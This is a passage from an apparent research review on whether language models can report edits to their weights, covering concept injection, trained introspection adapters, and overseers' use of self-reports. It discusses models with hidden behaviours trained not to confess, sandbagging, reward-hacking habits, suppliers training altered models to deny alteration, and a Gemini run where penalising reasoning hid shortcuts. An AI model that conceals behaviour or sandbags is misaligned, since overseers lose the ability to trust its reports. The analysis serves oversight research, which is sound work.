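Although a ROME edit changes a network's weights and an injection changes only its activations, the two can affect later layers in the same way. When an edited model processes the name "Eiffel Tower", the edited matrix returns v\* where it used to return Wk\*. For the rest of the computation, this is the same as adding the vector v\* − Wk\* to the activations at that one token. The edit therefore behaves like an injection that recurs every time a prompt names the tower, and the unedited layers above could react to it as they would to any other injection.

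A ROME edit, however, gives a model less to react to than Lindsey's injected vectors did. Lindsey's vectors were unrelated to the conversation, such as a vector for bread injected during a question about injected thoughts. ROME searches for a vector that the later layers will turn into "Rome", a sensible answer to a question about where something is. The edit also acts at a single token, while Lindsey kept injecting throughout the model's reply.

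Another of Lindsey's experiments shows a different obstacle. He forced Claude to answer "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally said it was an accident. When he had also injected "bread" into its activations before the forced answer, it more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason. The model seems to compare what it said with what it had been about to say. After a weight edit, the two match because the same edited weights produce both, so a model that has answered "Rome" would find that it had intended to.

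SDF changes weights throughout the network, possibly including those the model would use to detect that something is wrong. The model also can't compare its current state with an unchanged one from earlier in the conversation, because the change was there from the start.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of the injection test that is closer to a ROME edit. A model stores intermediate results for text it has processed, and later tokens can draw on them. The researchers injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the scripted first exchange of a conversation. They then switched the injection off and asked the model about it. The model could answer correctly only by drawing on those stored results, much as an edited model would have to draw on what it stored while reading "Eiffel Tower".

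When asked a plain question, the model almost always denied the injection. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. The researchers then added the summary of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a model might be able to access its earlier states. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one.

Even when the model denied an injection, its activations could still contain information about it. Under the logit lens, an injection made "yes" very likely at around layers 58 to 62 of 64, but that probability fell sharply in the last two or three layers. If something similar happens after an edit, a model could say "no" while activations in its earlier layers favoured "yes", and anyone who read only the reply would underestimate what the model had detected.

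However, the prompt's effect was unpredictable. The same document helped Qwen but reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. An overseer can't choose the right prompt for an unknown edit without first testing prompts on known edits.

In one condition, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues described the change to the model as finetuning of its weights, although they had changed only its activations. With the helpful document, the model was right about whether a change had occurred 84% of the time under this false description and 70% of the time under the true one. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a report about altered weights, but the report was false, since the model agreed that its weights had been changed when only its activations had. The researchers conclude that the model cannot tell what kind of intervention took place.

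### Detecting an intervention or just something odd?

That result fits the main objection from Singh and colleagues. In Lindsey's design, "someone changed my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so success can't show which of the two the model detects. To separate them, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, where they left the activations alone but put an instruction in the prompt, such as "You are obsessed with X".

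When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B could choose only between an injected thought and no intervention, they reproduced the pattern that Lindsey found in Claude. But they often labelled the gaslight trials as injections too. That alone doesn't count heavily against them, because the prompt had tampered with them and they had no better option. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, for manipulation through the text. Llama then performed near chance and mostly chose "activations", while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B also did well with two options and failed with three.

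They don't conclude that models are unable to introspect, and they think training could probably teach a model to tell the two apart. They claim that the reports fit a general sensitivity to irregularity. That sensitivity would work best on edits that make the model's state unusual, as a crude ROME edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome might. An SDF edit would be much harder to notice, because it trains the model on thousands of documents that treat the new fact as normal.

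*Introspection or entropy?* questions whether the models detect even an irregularity. The post examines 14 open models with 50 injected concepts and finds that injection tends to shrink the gap between a model's scores for "yes" and "no" on any question. As a result, a model that would confidently have answered "no" says "yes" more often.

Lindsey had tried to rule this out by injecting concepts during unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. According to the post, counting answers can miss the effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that injection halves the lead of "no" over "yes" on every question. On "Is the Earth flat?", the lead falls from 8 points to 4 and the probability of "yes" rises from 0.03% to 1.8%, which would hardly show in a count of answers. On the detection question, the lead falls from 2 points to 1 and the probability rises from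 12% to 27%. This larger rise looks like detection, although the lead fell by more points on the first question.

Measured in points, the shift towards "yes" was on average no larger for the detection question than for factual ones (a difference of 0.013, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.16). The difference varied widely between models, from +4.14 in a small Qwen model to −2.83 in a larger one, so a single explanation may not fit every model. In a second test, the post's author asked models whether they detected a thought about one concept, such as oceans, while injecting a very different one, such as masquerades. None of the 14 models said "yes" significantly more often when the concept in the question was the one injected.

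A third test used the reverse question, whether this was a trial with no injection. If injection only weakens confidence, answers to factual questions where "yes" is obviously correct should move towards "no". Many did, but others didn't, and the author does not know why.

One of the researchers behind *Latent Introspection* replied in the comments that the post's experiments left the injection running while the model answered, which adds noise to the answer and directly promotes the name of the injected concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had switched the injection off before their model answered. They also asked the model to choose the injected concept from a list of nine. Its internal probabilities identified "programming" and "death" nearly every time, but never "cats" or "bread". Under the best prompt, its choices carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the injected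 concept.

The reply answers the second test well, because a general loss of confidence wouldn't help a model choose the right concept. It answers the first less fully. In *Latent Introspection*, injection barely changed the answers to questions with obvious answers, but it shifted answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Under several prompts, these answers shifted more than the answer to the detection question did. The reply also doesn't resolve Singh and colleagues' objection. Injecting "death" may make the stored results look as though the earlier conversation had been about death, and the model could choose the word for that reason, without representing that anyone had interfered.

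Some of these difficulties come from asking for a yes-or-no verdict. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) instead alters a model's own answer and checks whether the model reacts without being prompted. It also cites two earlier experiments that altered a model's written reasoning and then asked the model about it, and detection rates in those were modest. Altered text is easier for a model to examine than altered weights, because the model can reread the text.

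The injection evidence is also limited to particular models. The Claude models that Lindsey tested were at least a generation old by late 2026, and outside researchers cannot inject concepts into them. Most of the open models in the replications date from 2024 and 2025. Lindsey's two most capable models did best, which suggests that newer ones might do better, but capability predicted performance poorly among the rest.

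### Does the answer come from inside the model?

Song, Mahowald and Hu tested whether a model's statements about its own knowledge draw on that knowledge at all. They tested 21 open models, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights, on grammar and next-word prediction. For each pair of sentences, they measured which one the model gave a higher probability, then asked it which was the better English sentence. Both methods gave good accuracy, but the strength of a model's preference under one method correlated only weakly with its strength under the other, never above 0.25.

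Each model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a near-twin, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point. If models had access to their own probabilities, their answers should have matched those better. How well one model's answers matched another's probabilities depended on how similar the two models were, with no extra advantage when they were the same model. The results for word prediction were the same, even on random sequences of words, which have no correct answer that could lead the models to agree.

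If the pattern holds for facts, an edited model's statements about its own knowledge would describe the unedited model about as well as the edited one. A difference in training may explain the conflict with Binder and colleagues, who trained their models to predict themselves, whereas these 21 models had no such training. Song, Mahowald and Hu also object that Binder and colleagues did not explicitly control for how similar their models were.

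Singh and colleagues found a similar shortcut in another group's experiment on factual beliefs. That group gave models a fact they knew, such as the capital of France, together with false evidence for another answer, such as Rome. The researchers used the model's activations to measure how strongly it held each belief, sorted the results into three levels, and had the model predict the level from examples. Llama 3 70B correctly predicted the level of its belief in the true answer 46% of the time. Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on only the model's vectors for the words "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them, and the classifier was right 50% of the time.

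The names alone therefore carry enough information to match the model's performance, perhaps because some names are more common than others. A report based on such cues can't track an edit, because ROME doesn't change the initial vectors for "Eiffel Tower" and "Rome".

Atkinson and colleagues found that choosing and reporting relied on overlapping weights in the models that reported their preferences accurately. To test whether the overlap was more than a correlation, they ranked the weight matrices by their importance for one task, switched off all but the top few, and tested the model on the other task. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the finetuning's effect.

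They also improved the reports without training on them. When they trained all 40 layers of a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights, it learned to choose well but could not report its preferences. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, it reported them much more accurately. So where training stores a preference affects whether the model can describe it, at least for simple preferences like these.

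The test works better on groups of models than on single ones. Overlap varied widely among the accurate models, and some had no more than the inaccurate ones, so low overlap doesn't show that a report is wrong. But the method doesn't require understanding the report, and it could be adapted to a yes-or-no question about an edit. A researcher could ask a model whether someone altered its information about the Eiffel Tower and, if the answer is "yes", restore the original weights and ask again. If the answer is still "yes", the edit didn't cause it.

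## Can a model be trained to describe a change in its weights?

*Tell Me About Yourself* reported that finetuned models can sometimes describe a tendency they have just learned. They don't do this reliably, so several teams have tried to train the ability. The task is well suited to training because researchers can make thousands of altered copies of a model and know the correct description of each one.

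### Diff Interpretation Tuning, step by step

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call their method Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT). A "diff" is the difference between a model's weights before and after finetuning. The method has four steps:

1. Choose one question, such as "What topic were you trained on?", and thousands of possible answers.
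2. For each answer, finetune a separate copy of the same model so that the answer is true of that copy.
3. Train a single LoRA adapter that all the copies share. Attach it to a copy, ask the question, and adjust only the adapter to make that copy's right answer more probable. Repeat with the other copies.
4. Attach the finished adapter to copies that played no part in its training, and ask them the question.

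The third step minimises the loss

L(A) = −(1/n) Σ_i Σ_t log P_i(y_i,t | q, y_i,<t)

where A is the adapter, n is the number of copies and q is the question. The right answer for copy i has tokens y_i,t, and y_i,<t stands for the tokens before token t. P_i is the probability that copy i assigns with the adapter attached. The loss is low when every copy gives its own right answer a high probability. Since the adapter is the same for all copies, it can't contain the answer for a copy it has never met, so that answer has to come from the copy's own weights.

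### A topic hidden behind a code

Goel and colleagues first made each of 4,760 copies favor a different topic, such as the NBA. A copy showed this preference only if the prompt began with the right code, for example "Your SEP code is 432" followed by any three digits. Otherwise it answered much as the original model would. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on the other 100. Another model graded each answer from 1 (unrelated to the true topic) to 5 (practically the same).

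Copies of Qwen3-4B averaged 1.21 on the plain question without the adapter and 4.76 with it. For comparison, the researchers asked each copy 20 ordinary questions and had another model guess the topic from the replies. The guesses scored 4.73 when every question began with the right code and 1.38 without it. The adapter therefore did about as well without the code as the guessing model did with it.

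The adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, scoring 4.66. It was less consistent on copies made by finetuning every weight instead of adding a LoRA correction, scoring 4.58 for Gemma3-4B but 2.75 for Qwen3-4B.

When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to name the code rather than the topic, it failed on all 100 test copies of each of five models. They tentatively suggest that a copy can name its topic by starting to behave as if the code were present. To name the code, the copy would have to work backwards from whatever in the network recognises the code, which may be much harder.

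### A headline the model never saw

A second experiment is closer to factual knowledge. The researchers generated 8,860 headlines, such as one about a dragon boat race in Vancouver, and had GPT-4o mini write 100 short stories for each. Each story spread the headline's content over several sentences, so that no single sentence stated it. A copy of the model finetuned on one headline's stories then had to answer "What news headline have you been trained on?" The test again used 100 copies.

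| Average score, 1 to 5 | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 questions about its training | 1.98 | 2.25 |
| Copy writes a story, another model summarises it | 3.65 | 4.11 |
| Plain question with the adapter | 4.22 | 4.56 |

The adapter did best, but asking a copy for a story did almost as well. The finetuning had used only one prompt, "Please generate a short news story", so a copy would write about its event whenever it got that prompt. The content was easy to bring out, and the adapter mainly got the copy to state it when asked about training.

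Answers with high scores can still contain errors. One about the Vancouver race scored 5 although it added a crowd of "over 10,000 spectators" that wasn't in the headline. Another answer scored 3 although it reversed the story. In the headline, officials took money from a library to repair roads, but in the answer they delayed road repairs. Of Qwen3-4B's answers, 46% scored 5 and 39% scored 4.

Neither adapter worked on the other's task. On Qwen3-4B, the topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines and the headline adapter scored 1.22 on topics, hardly better than the scores from asking the plain question. Anyone using such an adapter would need to know in advance what kind of change to look for.

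### Introspection adapters

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that limit with a larger model and more varied training. They built 682 finetuned models in eight categories. Some brought up tidal pools in any context, some played down fire risks, and some answered maths questions correctly only when given a password. They trained an adapter much as in DIT, then trained it further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of reports to make the accurate one more probable relative to the inaccurate one.

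They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with hidden behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests. Some of these behaviours were implanted with synthetic document finetuning, and every model was trained not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right 59% of the time when the investigator used the adapter, and 53% of the time when it used the next-best tool.

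Another test model had 52 habits that exploited flaws in how an automatic grader scored its answers. It admitted 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it. It never stated their shared aim, which was to get high scores.

The adapter seems to get a model to describe what is distinctive about its behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is new, so the descriptions aren't strictly reports of change. In one experiment, Shenoy and colleagues trained an adapter on copies of a model that already had a hidden behaviour, then attached it to that model with no further finetuning. Although there was no change to report, the model described its hidden behaviour in 8% to 10% of answers. When finetuning had added the same behaviours afterwards, the rates were 22% and 26%.

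### How often are the descriptions false?

When a model has no implanted behaviour, the adapter tends to report one anyway, based on examples from its training. For instance, it repeatedly and falsely reported that the model plays down medical emergencies. Shenoy and colleagues list this high false-positive rate as the method's first limitation.

Two models from the UK AI Security Institute deliberately underperformed on some tasks, which researchers call sandbagging. With the adapter, 33.0% of their answers claimed some form of sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that don't sandbag. The sandbagging models were only about twice as likely to make the claim. If, hypothetically, one model in ten sandbagged, one such claim would raise the chance that a model was sandbagging from 10% to 19%. The answers also usually got the details wrong, describing passwords and subjects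 from the adapter's own training.

Much of the information that the adapter helps a model report seems to be available in the model without it. In Qwen3-14B, adding one fixed vector to the activations at layer 20 made correct reports 2.38 times as common. The vector was the same for every finetuned model, so it couldn't have supplied the information about what each had learned.

*Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, describes a small experiment with a similar result. Steering Llama 3.3 70B towards the role of a spy matched the adapter's detection rate, although the steering vector came from unrelated role-play. One example suggests a flaw in how such tests count success. A model had learned to explain everything as a circular journey. When asked what was unusual about it, the steered model replied that talking to it felt like a journey that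 comes "full circle". The reply may just be an instance of the habit rather than a report of it, and a grader who sees only the text can't easily tell which.

### Side effects that nobody trained

In these experiments, researchers had deliberately introduced the change to be reported. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied side effects of finetuning instead. They downloaded 213 finetuned versions of two models from the sharing site Hugging Face. They sent each version 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and compared its compliance with the original model's to see whether finetuning had made it safer or riskier. They then trained adapters to report the direction of the shift in nine of the categories.

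They also designed a new adapter, the Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter (DAIA). An ordinary adapter receives only the input to each layer. DAIA receives the output of the original weights and, separately, what the finetuning adds to that output.

| Direction correct, % (safer, riskier or unchanged) | Qwen3-14B, new models | Gemma3-12B, new models | Qwen3-14B, new models and categories | Gemma3-12B, new models and categories |
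|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 12.9 | 29.4 | 22.3 | 31.8 |
| Always the commonest answer | 64.6 | 53.7 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| Probe on the activations | 66.4 | 50.9 | 45.0 | 47.1 |
| Ordinary adapter | 71.6 | 52.7 | 47.0 | 43.6 |
| DAIA | 72.6 | 60.6 | 56.3 | 51.9 |

Without an adapter, the finetuned models did worse than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. DAIA was the most accurate method, but on new models and new categories it gave the wrong direction 44% of the time for Qwen and 48% for Gemma. On Gemma, it beat always giving the same answer by less than one point. The ordinary adapter, which works like those of Shenoy and colleagues, did worse than this baseline in three of the four columns.

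### The Imprint Reader and single facts

In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) ran the experiment closest to knowledge editing. They took facts from question sets such as SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam, wrote eight question-and-answer versions of each fact, and finetuned a temporary copy of Qwen3-14B on each fact with LoRA. They kept only facts that the model could answer questions about after this training but not before, so a later failure to describe a fact can't mean that the model never learned it.

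The Reader is another copy of Qwen3-14B, and the researchers trained all of its weights instead of an adapter. In each round they added one stored LoRA change to the Reader, asked what the change contained, adjusted the Reader to make the right description more probable, and removed the change. The loss is

−log p(k | m, θ_R ⊕ Δθ_k)

where k is the sentence that states the fact, m is the question, θ_R is the Reader's weights, Δθ_k is the stored change and ⊕ means adding one to the other. Only θ_R changes during training.

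The questions contain no hint of the content, such as a topic or a person's name. For example, a question might ask the Reader to summarise the knowledge change it has just experienced. The researchers drew the questions from a pool of 224, independently of the fact. The training set had 8,592 facts and 8,592 behaviours.

A quarter of each training batch consisted of controls, half of them empty changes and half random noise. The Reader was trained to reply to both that it found nothing new. The loss on both controls fell quickly, so the Reader came to give that reply a high probability. But Chen and colleagues don't report how often it still produces a false fact for an empty change, or how often it replies "nothing new" to a real one.

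The test used 100 new facts and 100 new behaviours, and the Reader answered 100 times for each. Pass@100 is the share of changes for which at least one of the 100 answers conveyed the complete target. It was 2% for facts and 16% for behaviours.

That is two facts out of 100. Between 2 and 200 of the 10,000 answers about facts were correct, or 0.02% to 2%. Someone who didn't already know the fact also couldn't pick the right answer out of the 100.

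The grading was strict, which may hide partial successes. An answer had to include the subject, the relation and the value, so "Rome" alone would fail for the Eiffel Tower. A separate measurement suggests that the Reader does get some information from the weight change. The right description was about 13% more probable per token with its own change attached than with the change for another item of the same type, or about 12 times as probable over a 20-token sentence. But this average combines facts and behaviours, so it doesn't show how much the Reader picks up about facts alone.

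### Why do headlines work when facts mostly fail?

Model size and amount of training data can't explain the difference. The headline adapters worked on models with 4 billion weights and learned from 8,760 examples, while the Reader has 14 billion weights and learned from about as many facts. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, since a headline could score 4 or 5 for getting the gist right, while a fact had to be complete. The headlines also shared one style and one fixed question.

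A more basic difference is how widely each change affects the model. A copy trained on 100 stories about a boat race brings up the race whenever someone asks for a news story. A single fact may show only when a question names its subject, and a question without hints never names it. Changes in behaviour have wider effects than a single fact but narrower effects than the stories.

The structure of a LoRA change may create another obstacle. Its two thin matrices, B and A, add B(Ax) to the output for an input x. A determines which inputs activate the change, and B determines what it can add. If a researcher finetuned a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, "Rome" would mostly be encoded in B and the tower in A. When the model answers a question, later layers receive only what B adds, so the model might be able to identify "Rome" but would have to work backwards from the output to the input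 to identify the tower. Naming the subject would then be the same kind of problem as naming the hidden code, which was never achieved with DIT.

If so, naming the subject in the question should help. Shenoy and colleagues trained one adapter to also answer yes-or-no questions, including whether the model had a particular behaviour, and its answers were correct more than 90% of the time. The tests of headlines and facts didn't include any questions of this kind.

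### Self-report or instrument?

It is debatable whether the edited model is the one giving these descriptions. Weight changes can be added in any order, so adding an adapter to a finetuned model gives the same network as adding the weight changes from finetuning to a model that already has the adapter. Goel and colleagues point out that this network can validly be seen either as a finetuned model that has gained the ability to describe itself, or as a trained instrument, made up of the original model and the adapter, that takes the finetuning as its input.

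The Imprint Reader fits the second description better, because its own weights have changed throughout and it reads each stored change as an object. DAIA is even further from self-report. It passes the finetuning's contribution only through the adapter, instead of adding it to the layer's output as usual, so the network that answers no longer runs as the finetuned model does.

An output of this kind can still track an edit, but that doesn't show that the output is introspection. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that it is introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense.

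The distinction matters most to people who use the model without the adapter. If they ask a copy with a hidden topic what it was trained on, they get the kind of answer that scored 1.21. Accurate descriptions with the adapter don't make what the model says about itself without the adapter more reliable.

A developer who has the weights can use the method as an instrument and check only how often it is wrong on the kind of change at hand. Its advantage over ordinary questioning is that it can get reports from models trained to deny their behaviour. But each adapter fits only one base model, and Yoshida and colleagues found that a probe can do about as well for a simple verdict such as "safer" or "riskier". An adapter is more useful when the developer wants a description in words.

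### ROME edits and models that inspect their own weights

All the changes in these experiments came from finetuning, mostly with LoRA. None of the four projects tested ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit. Testing a ROME edit would be easy, since it has the same form as a rank-one LoRA update to a single matrix. But a question without hints would probably work even less well than it did after finetuning, because a ROME edit has almost no effect until someone names its subject.

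Although the Reader can rarely put a weight change into words, it can help to choose edits. Chen and colleagues calculated which weights most affected the Reader's probability of saying that it had learned to refuse harmful requests. They used this calculation to choose 0.5% of the rows in the original model's weight matrices and set them to zero. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 57.9% to 64.1%. When they used a sentence about relaxing refusals instead, refusals fell to 55.4%.

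A model with programming tools can examine its weights as data, without training in self-description. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-weight model access to a damaged copy of itself. They had replaced eight rows of one matrix with noise 200 times as large as the usual spread of its values, and told the model only that some values were corrupted. The model found the matrix and wrote new values, which raised the copy's accuracy on unseen maths problems from 0% to 33%. In another session, it edited its own undamaged weights and became 6.6 points more accurate. Three smaller models from the same family failed at both tasks.

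This doesn't show that a model could find an edited fact. The model was looking for a known problem, and the noise was large enough to stand out in simple statistics. A typical ROME edit would not be. If the model has the original weights, however, it can find a ROME edit by subtracting one set of weights from the other. Only one matrix will differ, and the difference will be one column multiplied by one row. That row should respond most strongly to the key of the edited subject, so the model could run a list of names through the network and see which produces the strongest response. Any other system with both sets of weights could do this equally well, so the model's report could be accurate without any privileged access.

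## When can overseers rely on what a model says about itself?

An overseer, meaning anyone responsible for checking a model, can rely on the model's self-reports if they are right often enough for the decision at hand, even if they don't come from introspection. The decision also determines which errors matter. A false "I don't know" from a shop's chatbot is a nuisance, but if a developer has tried to remove a model's knowledge of pathogens, the same answer could lead the developer to release a dangerous model.

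### Checking that hazardous knowledge is gone

Overseers can check whether unlearning removed hazardous knowledge by asking the model about it. A correct answer shows that the model still has the knowledge. But the overseer learns very little if the model says "I don't know", because refusal training after unlearning can produce the same reply in a model that has kept the knowledge.

Developers already allow for this when they measure dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model released with two levels of safeguards. To check whether the model deliberately underperformed on automated tests of chemical and biological risk, Anthropic took 500 transcripts from a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, because models with full safety training tend to refuse such questions. It also took 300 transcripts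 from cybersecurity tests of the ordinary version. Another model rated each transcript for signs of underperformance, and none scored above 1 out of 10.

The same precaution applies to unlearning, which Anthropic was not testing. If a developer unlearns a topic and then adds refusal training, it should test for remaining knowledge between the two steps, before refusals can hide it. The tests should include reworded questions, multiple-choice questions without an "I don't know" option, and probes on the activations. Any of these can reveal remaining knowledge, but finding none doesn't prove that the model has forgotten the topic. Probe results also need careful interpretation, since information in the activations may not affect the model's answers.

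### Interviewing a finetuned model

Yoshida and colleagues give the example of a developer who finetunes a customer-support model on ordinary dialogue and wonders whether it now refuses fewer harmful requests. Safety benchmarks could measure this, but repeating them for every new version takes a lot of work. Asking the model how its behaviour has changed would be an easier first check.

The interview requires the model to report how its behaviour has changed, and the evidence so far supports using its answer only as a lead. Yoshida and colleagues' finetuned models did worse than random guessing without an adapter, and with the best adapter they were right only a little over half the time on unfamiliar cases. A developer can use such answers to decide which tests to run first, but not which to skip.

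Finetuning can also change how a model talks about itself. Yoshida and colleagues cite research in which finetuning made models less likely to acknowledge the limits of their knowledge. A customer-support model trained on examples that always sound certain might therefore sound more certain that nothing has changed.

The developer can put the same questions to the original model to see which answers are new, then send both models the same harmful requests to measure refusals directly. These requests can still miss behaviour that appears only after a secret password, which an interview may help uncover. If a model with a trained adapter mentions a password, the developer has something specific to test, even if the details are wrong.

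### Sending doubtful answers to a person

Some systems let a model answer alone when it is confident and pass the remaining questions to a person. This requires the model's stated confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. It is unknown whether it still does so after an edit, and token probabilities can become a worse guide to correctness even for facts that were not edited.

Relying on a model's confidence after its weights are edited can let through many more errors. Suppose a company receives 10,000 questions and lets the model answer the 2,500 it is most confident about without review. At the error rates Anand measured before and after 1,000 cautious LoRA edits, the number of unreviewed wrong answers would rise from about 540 to 855, although staff would receive as many questions as before.

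Ordinary updates can also change when a model declines to answer. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions to be answered from memory. It gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score was about the same. If a company had a person handle every question the model declined to answer, switching from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 would send that person fewer questions and let more errors through.

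The outside check is a set of questions with known answers, and it should include questions about facts that nobody edited. The company runs it again after every edit or update to reset the confidence threshold. Staff also need to review a random sample of the confident answers, since otherwise they would never see the confident wrong answers, which are the errors that matter most here.

### Were these weights altered?

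Many organisations download a model's weights from someone other than its original developer. They may want to ask the model for a change report, an account of whether anyone has altered what it knows. We don't know how often a model would answer correctly unaided, so the following numbers are invented.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 such models are altered. An altered model reports the alteration 20% of the time, and an unaltered one wrongly reports an alteration 1% of the time.

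| Invented example | Altered | Unaltered | Total | Chance of alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reports an alteration | 20 | 9 | 29 | 20/29 ≈ 69% |
| Model denies one | 80 | 891 | 971 | 80/971 ≈ 8% |

An admission raises the chance that a model has been altered from 10% to about 69%, while a denial lowers it only to about 8%. Altered models report an alteration 20% of the time and unaltered models 1% of the time, so an admission multiplies the odds of an alteration by 20, from 1:9 to 20:9. A denial multiplies the odds by 0.81, which hardly changes them, because altered models deny an alteration 80% of the time and unaltered models 99% of the time. An overseer should investigate an admission and give a denial almost no weight.

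An admission is strong evidence only if false alarms are rare. If unaltered models reported an alteration 3% of the time instead of 1%, they would produce 27 false admissions alongside the 20 true ones, and an admission would raise the chance that a model had been altered to only 43%. These invented rates resemble Lindsey's best results for concept injection, but he had told the model what to look for, and his 100 control trials are too few to distinguish a 1% false-alarm rate from 3%.

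A malicious supplier could make denials less reliable by training altered models to always deny being altered. All 100 altered models would then be among the 991 that deny alteration. A model that denied it would have a 10.1% chance of having been altered, slightly higher than before anyone asked.

An organisation can check for edits much more reliably by comparing weights than by asking the model. If the original developer publishes a checksum, a short code computed from the file, the organisation can compute the checksum of its own copy, and a mismatch shows that the files differ. If it has the original weights, it can subtract one set from the other to see where they differ. Neither method can reveal a fact that the original developer implanted, because both only compare the copy with the original. A mismatch may also have a harmless cause, such as conversion to another file format. Without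 the original, the organisation has to rely on behavioural tests and on classifiers that detect edits, which work best when it can guess the editing method.

### Training the report itself

Each of these uses becomes harder when a developer rewards or penalises what the model says. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which this happened by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning, the text that a model produces while working towards an answer. The paper gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalise its models' written reasoning.

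Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives further details. The run was small and was not part of any production model. During training, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

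If the 26% rise applies to the shortcuts themselves, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while anyone who tracked only the words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, though two runs can't show how large the effect usually is.

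Trained refusals closely resemble the Gemini case in one respect. In both, training acts directly on what the model says, and its statements can change without a matching change in what they describe. The Gemini model mentioned fewer shortcuts while taking more, and a model put through unlearning can likewise learn to say "I don't know" while still picking the right answer from a list.

The cases also differ because Google's penalty was meant for the shortcuts and affected the written reasoning by mistake, whereas refusal training deliberately targets what the model says. A model may also need its written reasoning to solve a problem, so removing every mention of a shortcut could lower its performance, which favours keeping some of them. A reply to a question about what the model knows has no such role, because the model can know something without saying so. Training may therefore separate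 a refusal from the knowledge even more easily than it separated reasoning from behaviour, although nobody has compared the two directly.

Training only the final answer may not avoid the problem, because the effect can spread to the model's written reasoning, also called its chain of thought (CoT). *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note, reports this kind of spread. In one set-up, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on puzzles and penalised it for using a certain word in its output. One way such an effect can spread is that harmless-looking reasoning makes a harmless-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also reinforces the reasoning that came before it. Similarly, training a model to give reassuring replies about what it knows may also change the reasoning that an overseer would use to check those replies.

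A drop in admissions doesn't by itself mean that fewer models have been altered. In the worked example, 100 of 1,000 models are altered. Suppose training makes both altered and unaltered models ten times less likely to report an alteration, so that 2% of altered models and 0.1% of unaltered ones do so. Only about 3 of the 1,000 models would then report one, compared with 29 before, though the same 100 would still be altered. A model that did report an alteration would still have a 69% chance of having been altered.

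### How laboratories use self-reports

Anthropic interviews its models before release, mainly to learn about their welfare. For Mythos 5.1, an older Claude model conducted the interviews, varying its style and persona. The interviews started from 41 questions on topics such as consciousness, autonomy and the retirement of old models, with about 25 interviews for each question. On questions about potentially unpleasant aspects of its situation, Mythos 5.1 rated its feelings at 4.4 on average, where 4 is neutral and 7 is highly positive. In separate interviews in which it could read internal documents, every instance gave a rating of 5.

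Anthropic reports that the model's views were highly consistent and that leading questions hardly changed them. This consistency rules out some kinds of error, such as agreeing with the interviewer. It doesn't show that the answers are accurate, because a model that had learned one approved answer would be just as consistent. Anthropic gives the results limited weight, saying that they could reflect the model's character, tone, awareness of being tested or welfare, and that it can't yet separate these causes.

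The models' own responses express doubt about their self-reports. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5's responses repeatedly included requests for the company to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states. The most frequent concern in Mythos 5.1's responses was also the validity of its self-reports, and they often included the caveat that it might answer positively only because of its training. *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, relays Anthropic's figures for that model. Its responses described its self-reports as unreliable 97% of the time, citing its inability to introspect, and 74% of the time they included the same caveat about training.

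Such warnings are reasonable, but when a model adds the same one to 97% of its answers, it barely helps an overseer tell accurate reports from inaccurate ones. The model may also have learned the warning in training, just as it could have learned the reassuring answer it qualifies.

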